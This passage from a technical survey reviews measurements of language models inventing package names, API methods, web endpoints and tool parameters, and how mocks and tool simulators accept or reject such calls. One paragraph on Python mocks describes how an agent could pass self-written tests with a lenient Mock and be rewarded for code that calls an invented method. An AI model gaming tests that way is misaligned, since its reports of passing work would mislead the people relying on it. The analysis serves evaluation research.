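| The checks could not settle the name's status | 11 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

Rates fell by about a fifth for every model. The figure of 127 shared names also didn't match the study's own records, since the old method yields 139 names from Churilov's stored data. Of these, 26 came only from correct import lines, and most of the other names removed were those of packages that already existed.

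Churilov wrote the rules for the new checks before running them and published the plan with a log of later changes. The dates on the plan come from Churilov's own computer, so outsiders can't confirm them, but readers can see from the log which rules came after the first registry check.

### Other ways to get the count wrong

**Built-in modules.** Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `json`, need no installation and have no entry of their own on PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages. Counting built-in modules as inventions raised the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3% under default settings. The error reached 9.4 percentage points with one of the defences they tested.

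Earlier studies reportedly mistook built-in modules for invented packages, but it is unclear how much this affects the 2024 baseline. Churilov's earlier versions used the name lists that Spracklen and colleagues published, and none of the names they flagged was a built-in module. GPT-4 Turbo's entire Python rate was 3.59%, so this error cannot have added seven or nine points to it.

The count of invented packages depends on the date of the list used to check the names. An old list makes new packages look invented, as happened to Churilov. A list that is too new can miss invented names that someone has since registered. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) checks each model's names against the packages that existed at the end of its training data, which shows whether the model could have known the name. Churilov instead uses the date of the answer, which matters more to a user because it shows whether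 an install command would have worked.

GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, compared with 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An answer without code can't contain an invented package, which is why GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest generation-level rate of the five models even though it has the highest mention-level rate. Excluding these refusals moves it to the middle of the ranking. "Refusal" may be too strong a word for some of these answers, because Churilov counts replies that just say "none", and the 2024 instructions told models to reply "None" when a question needed no code.

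Spracklen and colleagues released their prompts in January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Churilov expects this to lower the measured rates but did not test this with new prompts. But the release also included code samples from the 2024 models, and a model trained on those samples could have learned the package names they invented.

All these studies count a package name as valid if it exists in the registry, even if the package does something unrelated to the task. Their rates therefore understate how often models guess. Churilov reports about 4.2 million names on npm and about 857,000 on PyPI, so a random guess is more likely to match a real package on npm.

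In Spracklen and colleagues' main test and in Churilov's, models answered from memory and could not search a registry or run the install command. An agent that can do either may discover that a package is missing and replace it. For such an agent, the rates of invented packages in these tests describe the first draft of its code, before it has run anything.

### Model size and programming language

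Larger models tend to invent fewer packages. *Importing Phantoms* tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust and found that the rate depended on the model's size, the language and how specific the request was. Some of its prompts ask for "five" libraries that do a given job, which encourages invention when a model can name only three real ones. Like Churilov's first versions, it treats import names as package names, so its Python rates are probably too high.

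Djire and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The share of package mentions that were invented was lower for the larger model each time, falling from 39.2% to 20.9% for DeepSeek's coding models, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Google's Gemma and from 47.9% to 27.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. The largest of the six models has 6.7 billion parameters. Open models of this size can run on an ordinary computer, but they still invent package names far more often than the models Churilov tested.

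Smaller models sometimes do better than larger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both of Churilov's measures. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper explained this partly by Haiku's use of extended thinking, but Churilov has withdrawn that explanation because neither Claude model had the feature switched on. In the 2024 baseline, the CodeLlama model with 13 billion parameters did better than the one with 34 billion in both languages.

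Results for a single model can also change dramatically from one study to the next. Two of DeepSeek's coding models appear in both the 2024 baseline and the tests by Djire and colleagues. These are their Python rates:

| Model | Spracklen and colleagues | Djire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion parameters | 13.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek, 6.7 billion parameters | 16.6% | 12.6% |

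The smaller model is slightly better in one study and far worse in the other. Randomness in the output probably doesn't explain this discrepancy, because the smaller model's rate rose further, to 44.3%, when Djire and colleagues made it always output the most likely word. The prompts and the wording of the question probably matter more. Differences of a few points between studies, such as 5.2% in 2024 and 3.6–5.0% in 2026, are small compared with that discrepancy.

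Rust and Ruby had the highest rates of invented packages. Across the eight models tested by Djire and colleagues, the pooled share of package names that were invented was about 25% in Python, 28% in JavaScript, 38% in Ruby and 44% in Rust. However, pooling gives the most weight to the model that names the most packages. Qwen's smallest model produced more than half of all the invented Rust names, and without it the Rust rate drops to about 33%. Djire and colleagues also average the rate over prompts, which limits the effect of any one long list. On that measure, the same Qwen model's Rust rate falls from 63.1% to 39.8%. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines Rust in more detail, on the grounds that the early studies concentrated on Python and JavaScript.

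### Prompts that already contain a fake name

All the rates above come from ordinary requests. Other tests put a nonexistent package in the prompt and check whether the model treats it as real. Djire and colleagues found that such prompts raised the share of invented packages by up to 45 percentage points. The two kinds of rate should be kept separate, which can be hard when a test mixes both kinds of request. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tests a detector for models that run locally, combines 195 ordinary coding requests with 105 adversarial ones.

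*Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026) tested 17 models with prompts about packages that don't exist. In one prompt, a user with a deadline wanted help with a fictitious npm package for loading settings from a file, and 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest rate in the study, but it said that a fictitious package for cleaning up user-submitted HTML came from Microsoft, which gives a reader a reason not to check.

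These tests show how readily a model accepts a user's mistake or a name planted in a document it reads. They can't update Churilov's rates, because the user supplied the invented name and the model only elaborated on it. Measuring rates for models released after March 2026 requires ordinary prompts, preferably a set that no model has seen.

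## Tests of invented methods, endpoints and parameters

Researchers count invented methods, endpoints and parameters by checking them against whatever defines the interface, which may be the installed library, a web service's published specification or a tool's schema. They have no central list to check against, as they do for packages with PyPI.

### Methods and arguments in library code

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, ran Python code that six models had written for three benchmarks whose tasks require libraries. They counted an "imaginary feature" whenever the code stopped because of a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a type error. Python raises a missing-attribute error for an invented method and a type error for an invented argument.

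The paper's abstract gives the rate as 8.1–40% of responses, but those figures look like shares of failed responses. In the results, 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's failures on one benchmark that involved imaginary features. On another benchmark, BigCodeBench, 20.4% of GPT-4's answers failed to run and 36.6% of those failures involved imaginary features, or about 7.5% of all its answers. Multiplying the same two percentages for each of the three small open models gives their published per-answer rates on BigCodeBench, which range from 7.6% for Qwen3 8B to 22.2% for Gemma2 2B.

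Even 7.5% overstates how often GPT-4 invented a name, because Python also raises these errors when a program uses a real method on the wrong kind of object. In pandas, a library for tables, a calculation can return a single column where the code expects a whole table, and the next method call fails. Miranda-Pena and colleagues classified 600 of the errors by hand and traced 34–57% of them, depending on the benchmark, to the flow of data and control through the program. They traced only 6–15% to what the library defines. Unclear prompts and faulty tests caused many of the others.

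Benchmarks run the code because tools that inspect Python without running it miss too many invented features. In this study, such tools caught between 14% and 85% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark. After the manual review, the researchers estimated that no such tool could catch more than 77%.

### Invented names and outdated names

Two examples from the same paper have different origins. In one, the code passes `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, a word counter in the scikit-learn library. `CountVectorizer` has an option called `token_pattern`, and the model seems to have invented a similar one. In the other, the code passes `use_line_collection` to a plotting function in Matplotlib. The paper calls this parameter imaginary too, but Matplotlib used to accept it and later removed it, so the model was repeating code that once worked.

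An older version of Matplotlib would run the second example, but no version of scikit-learn includes `punctuation_pattern`. Python gives the same kind of error for both, so a benchmark that runs code against a single version of a library can't distinguish invented names from removed ones. Someone has to check the library's older versions to tell them apart, which is worth doing when studying what causes invented names.

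Some benchmarks test whether models can write code for a specific library version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) has models write new code for a specified version of a Python library, often an old one, and runs the result. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), even leading models succeed on only 48–51% of tasks that specify a version. The failures include every kind of bug, not just wrong names.

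*When LLMs Lag Behind* also cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries, in which 25–38% of the models' library calls were deprecated. Developers deprecate a function when they plan to remove it, and until it is removed, it usually still works but prints a warning. After an upgrade to a version that has removed the function, the same code calls a function that does not exist.

Models are more likely to make invalid calls to rarely used interfaces than to popular ones. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of tasks that call cloud services. How common each call is was measured by counting its appearances in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code, and the models' calls were checked against stand-ins for the real interfaces, built from the official documentation. Models handled common calls well, but the share of valid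 calls dropped severely for rare ones, even in models that did well on general programming tests. The models are now old, but this is the pattern to expect if invented names come from pretraining.

### Endpoints and arguments of web services

A web request can go wrong in more places than a function call. The program has to get the address and HTTP method right and put each parameter in the correct place, which may be the path, query string, headers or body.

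*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAPIIBench, a test of 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. A typical task is to create a calendar with a given name and time zone. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the tasks from the services' specifications, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand and corrected 58.

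The model receives the task and the start of a line of JavaScript, and has to complete the request from memory. A controlled environment runs the code, intercepts the request before it is sent, and records its address, method and parameters. The researchers compare this record with the right answer and with the specification, so they can tell whether a wrong endpoint is real or invented.

In a second version of the test, the starting code contains the correct endpoint and the model only has to add the arguments. The table gives results for four of the models, counting only code that ran. The second column of percentages is 100% minus the other two address columns.

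| Model | Correct address | Valid address, but not the right one | Address not in the specification | Arguments not in the specification, when the code supplies the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Code Llama 70B | 72% | 13% | 15% | 9% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 60% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| CodeT5+ 16B | 32% | 29% | 39% | 25% |

GPT-4o chose a valid but wrong address more often than it invented one. A test that only checked whether the address exists would have missed those errors, just as the package studies miss errors where the model picks a real package that does something unrelated.

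The last column is a share of arguments, and a request can have several. For CodeT5+, 25% of arguments broke the specification, but 63% of requests contained at least one violation. For GPT-4o, the figures are 5% and 9%.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 open models. It adds 28 tasks taken from real code on GitHub that calls 11 services, including YouTube, Telegram and GitHub itself. An endpoint counts as invented if its combination of address and method is missing from the specification, even if the model only misspelled it. On average, models invented the endpoint in 31% of the original tasks and 29% of the new ones.

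Models completed an average of 47% of the new tasks correctly, against 13% of the earlier ones, presumably because popular services appear more often in training data. Oddly, they invented endpoints almost as often. The new set is small, though, so a single task moves a model's rate by 3.6 percentage points.

When the starting code supplied the endpoint, 39% of requests in the original tasks and 20% in the new ones contained a parameter that the specification doesn't list. Maninger and colleagues suggest that a model choosing its own endpoint can fall back on a familiar one, even if it is wrong, whereas a model given the endpoint may have to fill in arguments for an unfamiliar one.

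The newest models in either paper date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o completed 60% of requests correctly, compared with 30% for the best open model.

### Documentation in view

All of those requests came from memory. Maninger and colleagues also tried adding documentation to the prompt. For each task, a search program picked five endpoint descriptions from the specification, and the right one was among them 95.2% of the time. Invented endpoints fell by 82% on the original tasks but only by 10% on the tasks from real code. When the code supplied the endpoint, invented parameters fell by 60% and 51% on the two sets of tasks.

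When the code supplied the endpoint, documentation reduced invented parameters but barely changed average correctness, because models began adding real parameters that the task did not call for. Asana's `opt_pretty` option, for example, makes replies easier for a person to read while debugging. It appears in the description of every Asana endpoint, and models often included it.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) report a larger contrast in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, a study of difficult customers. They had agents serve simulated users in two environments and counted how often an agent used a parameter name that was not in the documentation. In MultiWOZ, where users book trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants, the agent has to call a helper function to get a tool's documentation. In τ-bench, where the agent works for an airline or a shop, the prompt contains the full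 documentation.

The table shows undocumented parameter names per conversation, first with a cooperative user and then with one who sends clipped or unfinished messages.

| Model | MultiWOZ, cooperative | MultiWOZ, unfinished messages | τ-bench, cooperative | τ-bench, unfinished messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.72 | 2.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.97 | 2.15 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
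| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.76 | 3.66 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.78 | 6.44 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Shim and colleagues explain that the errors occur when an agent calls a tool without first loading its documentation. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two environments also have different tools and tasks. But task difficulty can't explain the gap, because the τ-bench tasks are harder. GPT-4.1-mini completed 45.5% of them with a cooperative user, compared with 92.7% in MultiWOZ.

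In MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini used an undocumented parameter in about half of the conversations and still made nearly all the bookings, which suggests that most of these parameters did no lasting damage.

The harness in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) deliberately lists each tool's name and purpose but not its parameters. Agents wrote `duration` instead of the calendar tool's `duration_minutes`, and some copied the word `param` from the placeholder in the instructions. Most of GPT-4o-mini's calls failed validation.

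### Tool calls with the schema in view

GPT-4o-mini did far better in *MCP-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can use 250 tools on 28 Model Context Protocol servers. The agents work from the tools' schemas, and 98.1% of GPT-4o-mini's calls to existing tools matched those schemas. Each of the 104 tasks also comes with ten unneeded servers, which add more than a hundred irrelevant tools.

The benchmark scores the form of a call in two steps:

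valid tool name rate = calls that name an available tool ÷ all calls

schema compliance = calls whose parameters match the schema ÷ calls that name an available tool

The table shows both as error rates for seven of the 20 models. The last column is another language model's score, from 0 to 1, for whether the parameters were correct and complete for the task.

| Model | Calls to unknown tools | Calls that break the schema | Judged parameter accuracy |
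|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.749 |
| o3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.661 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.4% | 15.0% | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.310 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has the third-best overall score of the 20 models, but it called unknown tools more often than any other model in the top ten.

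A call can break the schema without containing an invented parameter, for example by omitting a required parameter or passing text where the tool requires a number. An invented parameter can also pass validation, because many schemas allow unlisted properties. The middle column could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of invented parameters.

Low error rates per call add up over a long task. GPT-5 broke the schema in 0.7% of its calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 13% chance of breaking it at least once, assuming the calls are independent.

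Choosing a tool and naming its parameters are partly separate skills. In *MCP-Flow* (2025), ToolACE-8B, a model specialised for tool use, picked the right tool 78.4% of the time but scored 37.2% on parameter names. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, reached 98.0% on tool choice and 80.8% on parameter names after training on MCP-Flow's data. The parameter score compares names with a reference answer, so models also lose points for using real parameters that are not in the reference.

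Both benchmarks give the agent a tool that fits the task. SimpleToolHalluBench, the test used in the Reasoning Trap experiments, withholds such a tool to see whether the model invents one.

### One model on different servers

Error rates also depend on the software that runs the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so other companies can sell access to them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot says that results are inconsistent across providers. It published a test that sends the same requests to each provider and checks whether the model calls a tool for the same requests as it does on Moonshot's own service, and whether the calls fit their schemas.

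vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran this test on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Each run has about 4,000 requests.

| Where Kimi K2 ran | Tool calls | Calls that failed parsing or validation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 0 | 0% |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 30 | 12% |
| vLLM, after corrections | 1,325 | 318 | 24% |

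The first attempt went badly mainly because vLLM left out a setting that marks where the model's turn begins, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. A second fault inserted stray formatting into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty. A third made vLLM discard usable calls because their IDs had a slightly unexpected format, which the model sometimes copied from earlier calls in the conversation.

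Correcting the prompts raised the number of valid calls from 218 to 1,007 but also doubled the share of calls that were invalid. A provider's schema-error rate can therefore look good because its copy of the model rarely calls tools.

Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator, `img_gen`, that appeared only in the earlier conversation. On Moonshot's service, a component called the Enforcer prevents this by letting the model write only the names of tools in the request, so the zero in the table is a result for the model and the Enforcer together. Without a run on Moonshot's servers with the Enforcer switched off, nobody can tell how many of the 318 errors come from the model and how many from vLLM.

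Moonshot gives a similar reason for testing providers. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it warns that trust in open models will collapse if users can't tell a model's defects from faults in how a provider runs it.

### Well-formed calls that are still wrong

A schema that requires a city to be text will accept a city the user didn't mean. Gurram used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools to measure the damage such errors cause. After an agent wrote its first call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call.

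Each altered run had a matching run of the same task and model without the change. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. In pairs where the agent's calls ran without a validation error, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points. With no error message, an agent could recover only by noticing that the reply was about the wrong city, patient or date.

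Scoring methods can also miss such errors. Three language models judging the same answers found an increase of only 2.5 points. The reference texts they used described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but did not give the correct temperature. Some servers report an error under a success code, as pgEdge's used to, so *MCPToolBench++* (2025) has a language model read each reply before counting a call as successful.

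### Why these rates don't compare with package rates

Churilov's package rates of 3.6–5.0% are not directly comparable with the 31% for web endpoints or GPT-5's 0.7% for tool calls, because the rates have different denominators and the models had different information.

| Name | What counts as an error | Measured per | What the model could consult | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, in Churilov's test | Name missing from the registry | Package mention | Nothing | 3.6–5.0% |
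| Web endpoint, in the 2026 test by Maninger and colleagues | Address and method not in the specification | Task | Nothing | 31% on average |
| Tool parameters, in *MCP-Bench* | Any mismatch with the schema | Call to an existing tool | The schema | 0.1–15.0% |
| Tool parameters in MultiWOZ, in the study by Shim and colleagues | Name missing from the documentation | Conversation | Documentation on request | 0.5–4.8 errors |

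The models also differ in age. Churilov tested models from 2025 and 2026, while the 31% is an average over open models from 2024 and earlier, many of them small.

A guessed package name may happen to exist, but a tool may have only five parameters, so almost any guessed parameter name will be wrong. Package tests therefore detect less of the guessing than parameter tests do.

The errors also have different consequences, because anyone can publish a package under an unregistered name, but only Slack can add an endpoint to its service.

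## What mocks and simulated tools do with an invalid call

As the reward arithmetic showed, lenient practice tools can fail to reduce an agent's habit of inventing names, or even reinforce it. Published mocks and simulators range from some that accept any name to one that rejected more than half of the valid calls in a test.

### Mocks in Python tests

Python's standard library offers both lenient and strict mocks. Suppose a company's client class, `OrderClient`, has one method, `list_orders`. An agent writes a function that calls a method that doesn't exist, then tests the function with a mock of the client.

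```python
from unittest.mock import Mock, create_autospec

class OrderClient:
    def list_orders(self, status=None):
        ...

def count_late_orders(client):
    return len(client.placeholder_late_orders())

loose = Mock()
loose.placeholder_late_orders.return_value = ["A17", "B02"]
print(count_late_orders(loose))    # prints 2

strict = create_autospec(OrderClient, instance=True)
print(count_late_orders(strict))   # AttributeError
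```

The first test passes because a plain `Mock` creates almost any attribute the code accesses, including the invented method. With the real client, the function would fail on its first run. `create_autospec` copies the methods and parameters of the real class, so the second test fails with "Mock object has no attribute 'placeholder_late_orders'".

A third option, `Mock(spec=OrderClient)`, copies the method names but not their parameters.

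| Call in the test | `Mock()` | `Mock(spec=OrderClient)` | `create_autospec(OrderClient, instance=True)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `client.placeholder_late_orders()` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `client.list_orders(placeholder_late_only=True)` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| `client.list_orders(status="placeholder_late")` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

None of the three catches the invented status in the last row, because the class doesn't define which values `status` can take.

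Even `create_autospec` misses some invented parameters. Many web clients have methods that accept any keyword argument and forward it to the service, so the mock accepts any keyword too. If the agent wrote `OrderClient` itself and put an invented method in it, the mock will include that method too. `create_autospec` also rejects some code that works, because it misses attributes that a class creates only when its constructor runs.

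An agent that tests its code with a plain `Mock` can truthfully report that all tests pass even if the code calls a method that doesn't exist. SWE-bench reduces this risk by running the project's own tests, although those may contain plain mocks too. If a training setup rewarded an agent for passing tests it had written itself, a plain `Mock` would let the agent earn the reward with code that calls an invented method.

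### Simulators that answer every call

A simulated tool can be as permissive as a plain `Mock` and give more convincing replies. The simplest kind prompts a language model for a plausible response, given the tool's documentation and the agent's call.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Gecko* that StableToolBench, a test environment with simulated web services, doesn't validate arguments and generates responses to all calls, including invalid ones that a real server would reject. They make a competing simulator, so this isn't a neutral description. It may also be out of date, because Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, gave the benchmark a simulator trained on real responses, including about 10,000 failed calls.

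In *PhGPO*, the agent can't invent a tool or parameter during practice. At each step, it picks a tool from a fixed list, then picks arguments from a stored set of common patterns for that tool. Even a simulator that accepted every call therefore couldn't reward the agent for inventing one. But the model doesn't learn to choose arguments at this stage, so the practice can't teach it correct parameter names.

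### Rules that run before the simulator replies

Other simulators have a program check each call before a language model answers it. Gecko, by Zhang and colleagues, lets an agent rehearse a task before using real tools. Its program checks that the tool exists, that the call includes every required argument and no unlisted ones, and that the values have the right types and fall within any limits in the schema. If a check fails, Gecko returns an error message.

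Gecko is stricter about unlisted parameters than the JSON Schema default and services such as Twilio's. An agent that practised on Gecko would get an error for an invented filter even where the real service would silently drop it.

Gecko then uses a language model to check rules that appear only in the tool's description. For example, the description of a stock-price tool may call for a ticker such as AAPL, so "Apple Inc." would be the wrong kind of value even though it is valid text.

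Zhang and colleagues tested both checks on single-call tasks with three models in the second role. Gecko accepted all the correct arguments and caught all the syntactic errors, as expected when a program compares a call with a schema. It caught 71% of the semantic errors (badly chosen values) with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B. Gecko instructs the model to treat an argument as valid when in doubt, which makes such misses more likely.

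*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar two-stage check on a much larger scale, for 73,883 tools that a language model made up. A program checks the tool name, the required parameters and the types. A model then looks for contradictions, such as a start date after the end date. The program's listed checks don't include unlisted parameters, so presumably the model has to notice them.

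*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SimSAT, a pipeline for making training data. Before its simulator replies to a call, a program checks for missing parameters and wrong types, but this check would not catch an extra parameter. The model that writes the reply sees the full specification and is instructed to return an error for a malformed call. In the late-orders example, the program would catch a missing login token, but the model would have to judge whether to reject `placeholder_late_only=true`.

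SynthTools and SimSAT produce transcripts for other models to imitate, so a lenient simulator would do a different kind of harm than in reinforcement learning. If the agent producing the transcripts invents a parameter and the simulator accepts it, the invented call can end up in the training data as an example of good practice. Both projects have a second check. Lee and colleagues have a model judge each finished transcript three times and keep it only if most verdicts are positive. While building tasks, Castellani and colleagues compare the agent's calls with known correct ones, which should expose an invented parameter even if the simulator missed it.

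### Invented packages are values

Checking names against a schema does little to catch invented packages. When an agent calls a tool such as `install_package(name="...")`, the tool and parameter are real and the package name is text, as the schema requires, so the call passes even if the package does not exist. An invented endpoint gets through in the same way if the agent passes a full URL to a general-purpose request tool, as does an invented method in code that the agent asks a tool to run.

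Gecko's instructions would make an invalid call succeed. If an agent looks up a record that the simulation has no information about, the model "MUST synthesize realistic" data instead of reporting that nothing was found. If a call creates or changes something, the model must report success unless that contradicts an earlier reply. A simulated installer following these instructions would probably report that it had installed a nonexistent package.

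This rule is sensible because Gecko works from a tool's description alone, without a copy of the database behind it. If it rejected every record it couldn't verify, it would reject most valid requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that Gecko is less suitable for tools that depend on hidden databases, and a package registry is such a database.

One of Gecko's own tests, which used simulated airline and retail tools from τ²-bench, avoided this problem by sending calls that only read data to the benchmark's real database. Gecko simulated the calls that changed data. An invented reservation number would therefore fail at the look-up. A simulated package installer could likewise check that a name exists in the real registry before reporting success.

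The simulators in SynthTools and SimSAT are less permissive with values, but only when they have something to compare the values with. SynthTools can keep a list of existing records, and a call that contradicts the list should fail. In one published example, a request for a regulation with the ID `INVALID-REG-999` gets a reply that the ID is invalid, but with a status of "PASS" and the code 200, the same fault that pgEdge found in its own server. SimSAT's simulator compares a call with its own earlier replies. In a published example, it makes up a food-delivery cart the first time the agent asks to see one, then keeps the contents consistent as the agent removes items.

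### Replaying real replies

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, took a different approach. A strong model first explored 993 real tools on 240 servers, and the researchers saved every call with its reply. Agents then trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator that works from this cache. If an agent's call is identical to a saved one, the simulator returns the saved reply. Otherwise, a language model compares the call with the most similar saved ones and does one of three things:

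- returns a saved reply if it judges the two calls equivalent, for instance when they differ only in the plural of a search term
- adapts a saved reply if the calls differ in a small detail, such as asking for the data in another file format
- returns an error if the call means something different from every similar call in the cache

Lu and colleagues counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls from 16 evaluations. The simulator returned the recorded reply to an identical call in 33.1% of cases, returned the recorded reply to an equivalent call in 18.4%, wrote an adapted reply in 13.8% and returned an error in 34.7%. The first two kinds of reply are exact copies of real output, and they made up 78.9% of the replies that weren't errors.

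A call with an invented parameter could still succeed. One training task asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and the cache holds a look-up of each domain. If an agent added `placeholder_brief=true` to a look-up, the call would no longer match the saved one exactly, but the language model might well judge it equivalent and return the real record. A real service that ignores unknown parameters would also return the record. An invented domain is more likely to produce an error, because a look-up of a different domain has a different meaning.

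Firefly rewards an attempt only if the final answer matches one taken from the recorded replies, so an agent that reached a wrong answer because it invented a filter would get no reward.

Firefly also rejects valid calls that nobody made during the exploration, such as a look-up of a third domain that isn't in the cache, so the 34.7% is not a rate of invented calls. An agent could learn from these rejections to avoid tools and parameters that work.

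Lu and colleagues think this risk is small. In successful attempts, about 24% of calls differed from the saved ones, so an agent can take a different route and still succeed. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls differed in a major way, and they conclude that the simulator mostly returns errors for calls that are really wrong. The first figure is reassuring, but the second doesn't prove much. Wrongly rejecting a valid call makes an attempt more likely to fail, so wrongful rejections could also explain why so many calls in failed attempts differ from the saved ones.

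### Which invented names get through

The table shows what the published rules imply for each kind of invented name. Except for those on Python mocks, the entries are inferences from the designs, not test results.

| Environment | Invented tool or method | Invented parameter | Invented value, such as a package name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain `Mock` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `create_autospec` | Rejects | Rejects, unless the method takes any keyword | Accepts |
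| StableToolBench, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | Unclear | Accepts | Accepts |
| *PhGPO* | Cannot arise | Cannot arise | Unclear |
| Gecko | Rejects | Rejects | Usually accepts |
| SynthTools | Rejects | Depends on the model | Accepts, unless it contradicts the listed records |
| SimSAT | Unclear | Depends on the model | Accepts, unless it contradicts earlier replies |
| Firefly | Rejects, unless a similar call is in the cache | May accept if the rest matches a saved call | Usually rejects |

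Invented tools are the easiest to catch, since a program only has to compare the name with a list. The last column matters most for coding agents. Only Firefly usually rejects an invented value there, because its cache comes from real services. Setups that run the agent's commands in a real Python installation also reject invented values, as long as pip can reach a registry.

### How well simulators imitate real failures

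A model may not follow a rule in its prompt, so several groups have compared simulated replies with real ones. Guo and colleagues used 100 failing calls to 22 web services that their simulator had not seen in training. GPT-4o rated each simulated reply from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted the documentation and the request. When GPT-4o simulated the services from documentation alone, its replies averaged 2.06. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, averaged 1.81, although it had the best score on successful calls (7.67).

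The simulator that Guo and colleagues trained on real responses scored 8.28 or 8.64 on the failing calls, depending on whether it reasoned before replying. It has only 7 billion parameters, so its advantage must come from the training. However, real error messages tend to be short and repetitive, so the trained simulator may have scored well partly because it had learned their usual wording. The ratings also don't show how often a prompted model reported success and how often it returned the wrong error.

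In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake. They took recordings of 25 successful and 25 failed calls to Lark, an office messaging and calendar app. They restored the app's state from before each call so that a simulator would not make a mistake merely because a user or calendar was missing.

One simulator worked only from the documentation. To build the other, annotators wrote valid calls, a language model made invalid versions of them, and the researchers ran both on the live service and recorded its behaviour. A language model then wrote Python code that reproduced that behaviour.

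| Simulator | Valid calls rejected | Failing calls accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From documentation only | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 53.3% |
| From recorded real calls | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 93.8% |

F1 combines the share of accepted calls that were valid with the share of valid calls that the simulator accepted. By this measure, the plain simulator did little better than a coin toss, and it was too strict more often than too lenient. Wang and colleagues explain that it made up constraints that Lark doesn't have. An agent trained on it would learn poorly which calls are valid, because it would see many correct parameters fail and some bad calls succeed.

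The sample is small, and eight acceptances out of 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 52%. The deliberately broken calls had wrong types, missing fields, out-of-range values or conflicting arguments. These categories did not include unlisted parameters, so even the better simulator may not treat an invented parameter as Lark does.

SynthTools was also too strict more often than too lenient. A model judged its replies to test calls and rated it correct on 95.9% of schema errors, 83.6% of violations of a tool's own constraints and 82.5% of valid calls. Of its mistakes, 58.3% were errors returned for valid calls and 10.0% were successes returned for invalid ones. The rest had the right status but the wrong content. Castellani and colleagues prefer this balance because a false error leads to another try, while a false success would enter the training data undetected. They discarded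 the tools that produced more than one mistake, so the released collection should do better than these figures.

### When the simulator can read the code

Simulators can recognise failures much better if they see the tool's source code. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the code, the current state of the system and a tool call, and asked them to predict the reply and every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the code.

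Only 20 of the 400 test calls fail. Six of the seven models reproduced the exact error message for 80–95% of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 15%, mostly because it returned the text of the message without the surrounding data structure. But in at least one case it reported that a workout had been scheduled when the real call had failed. All seven models correctly predicted that the failing calls would change nothing.

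We can learn little about invented names from these results. The published examples of failures include a security that isn't in the database and a call that must supply exactly one of two arguments. In both cases, the model can read an explicit check in the code. A developer who has the tool's code can also run it, which is how the benchmark got its answers.

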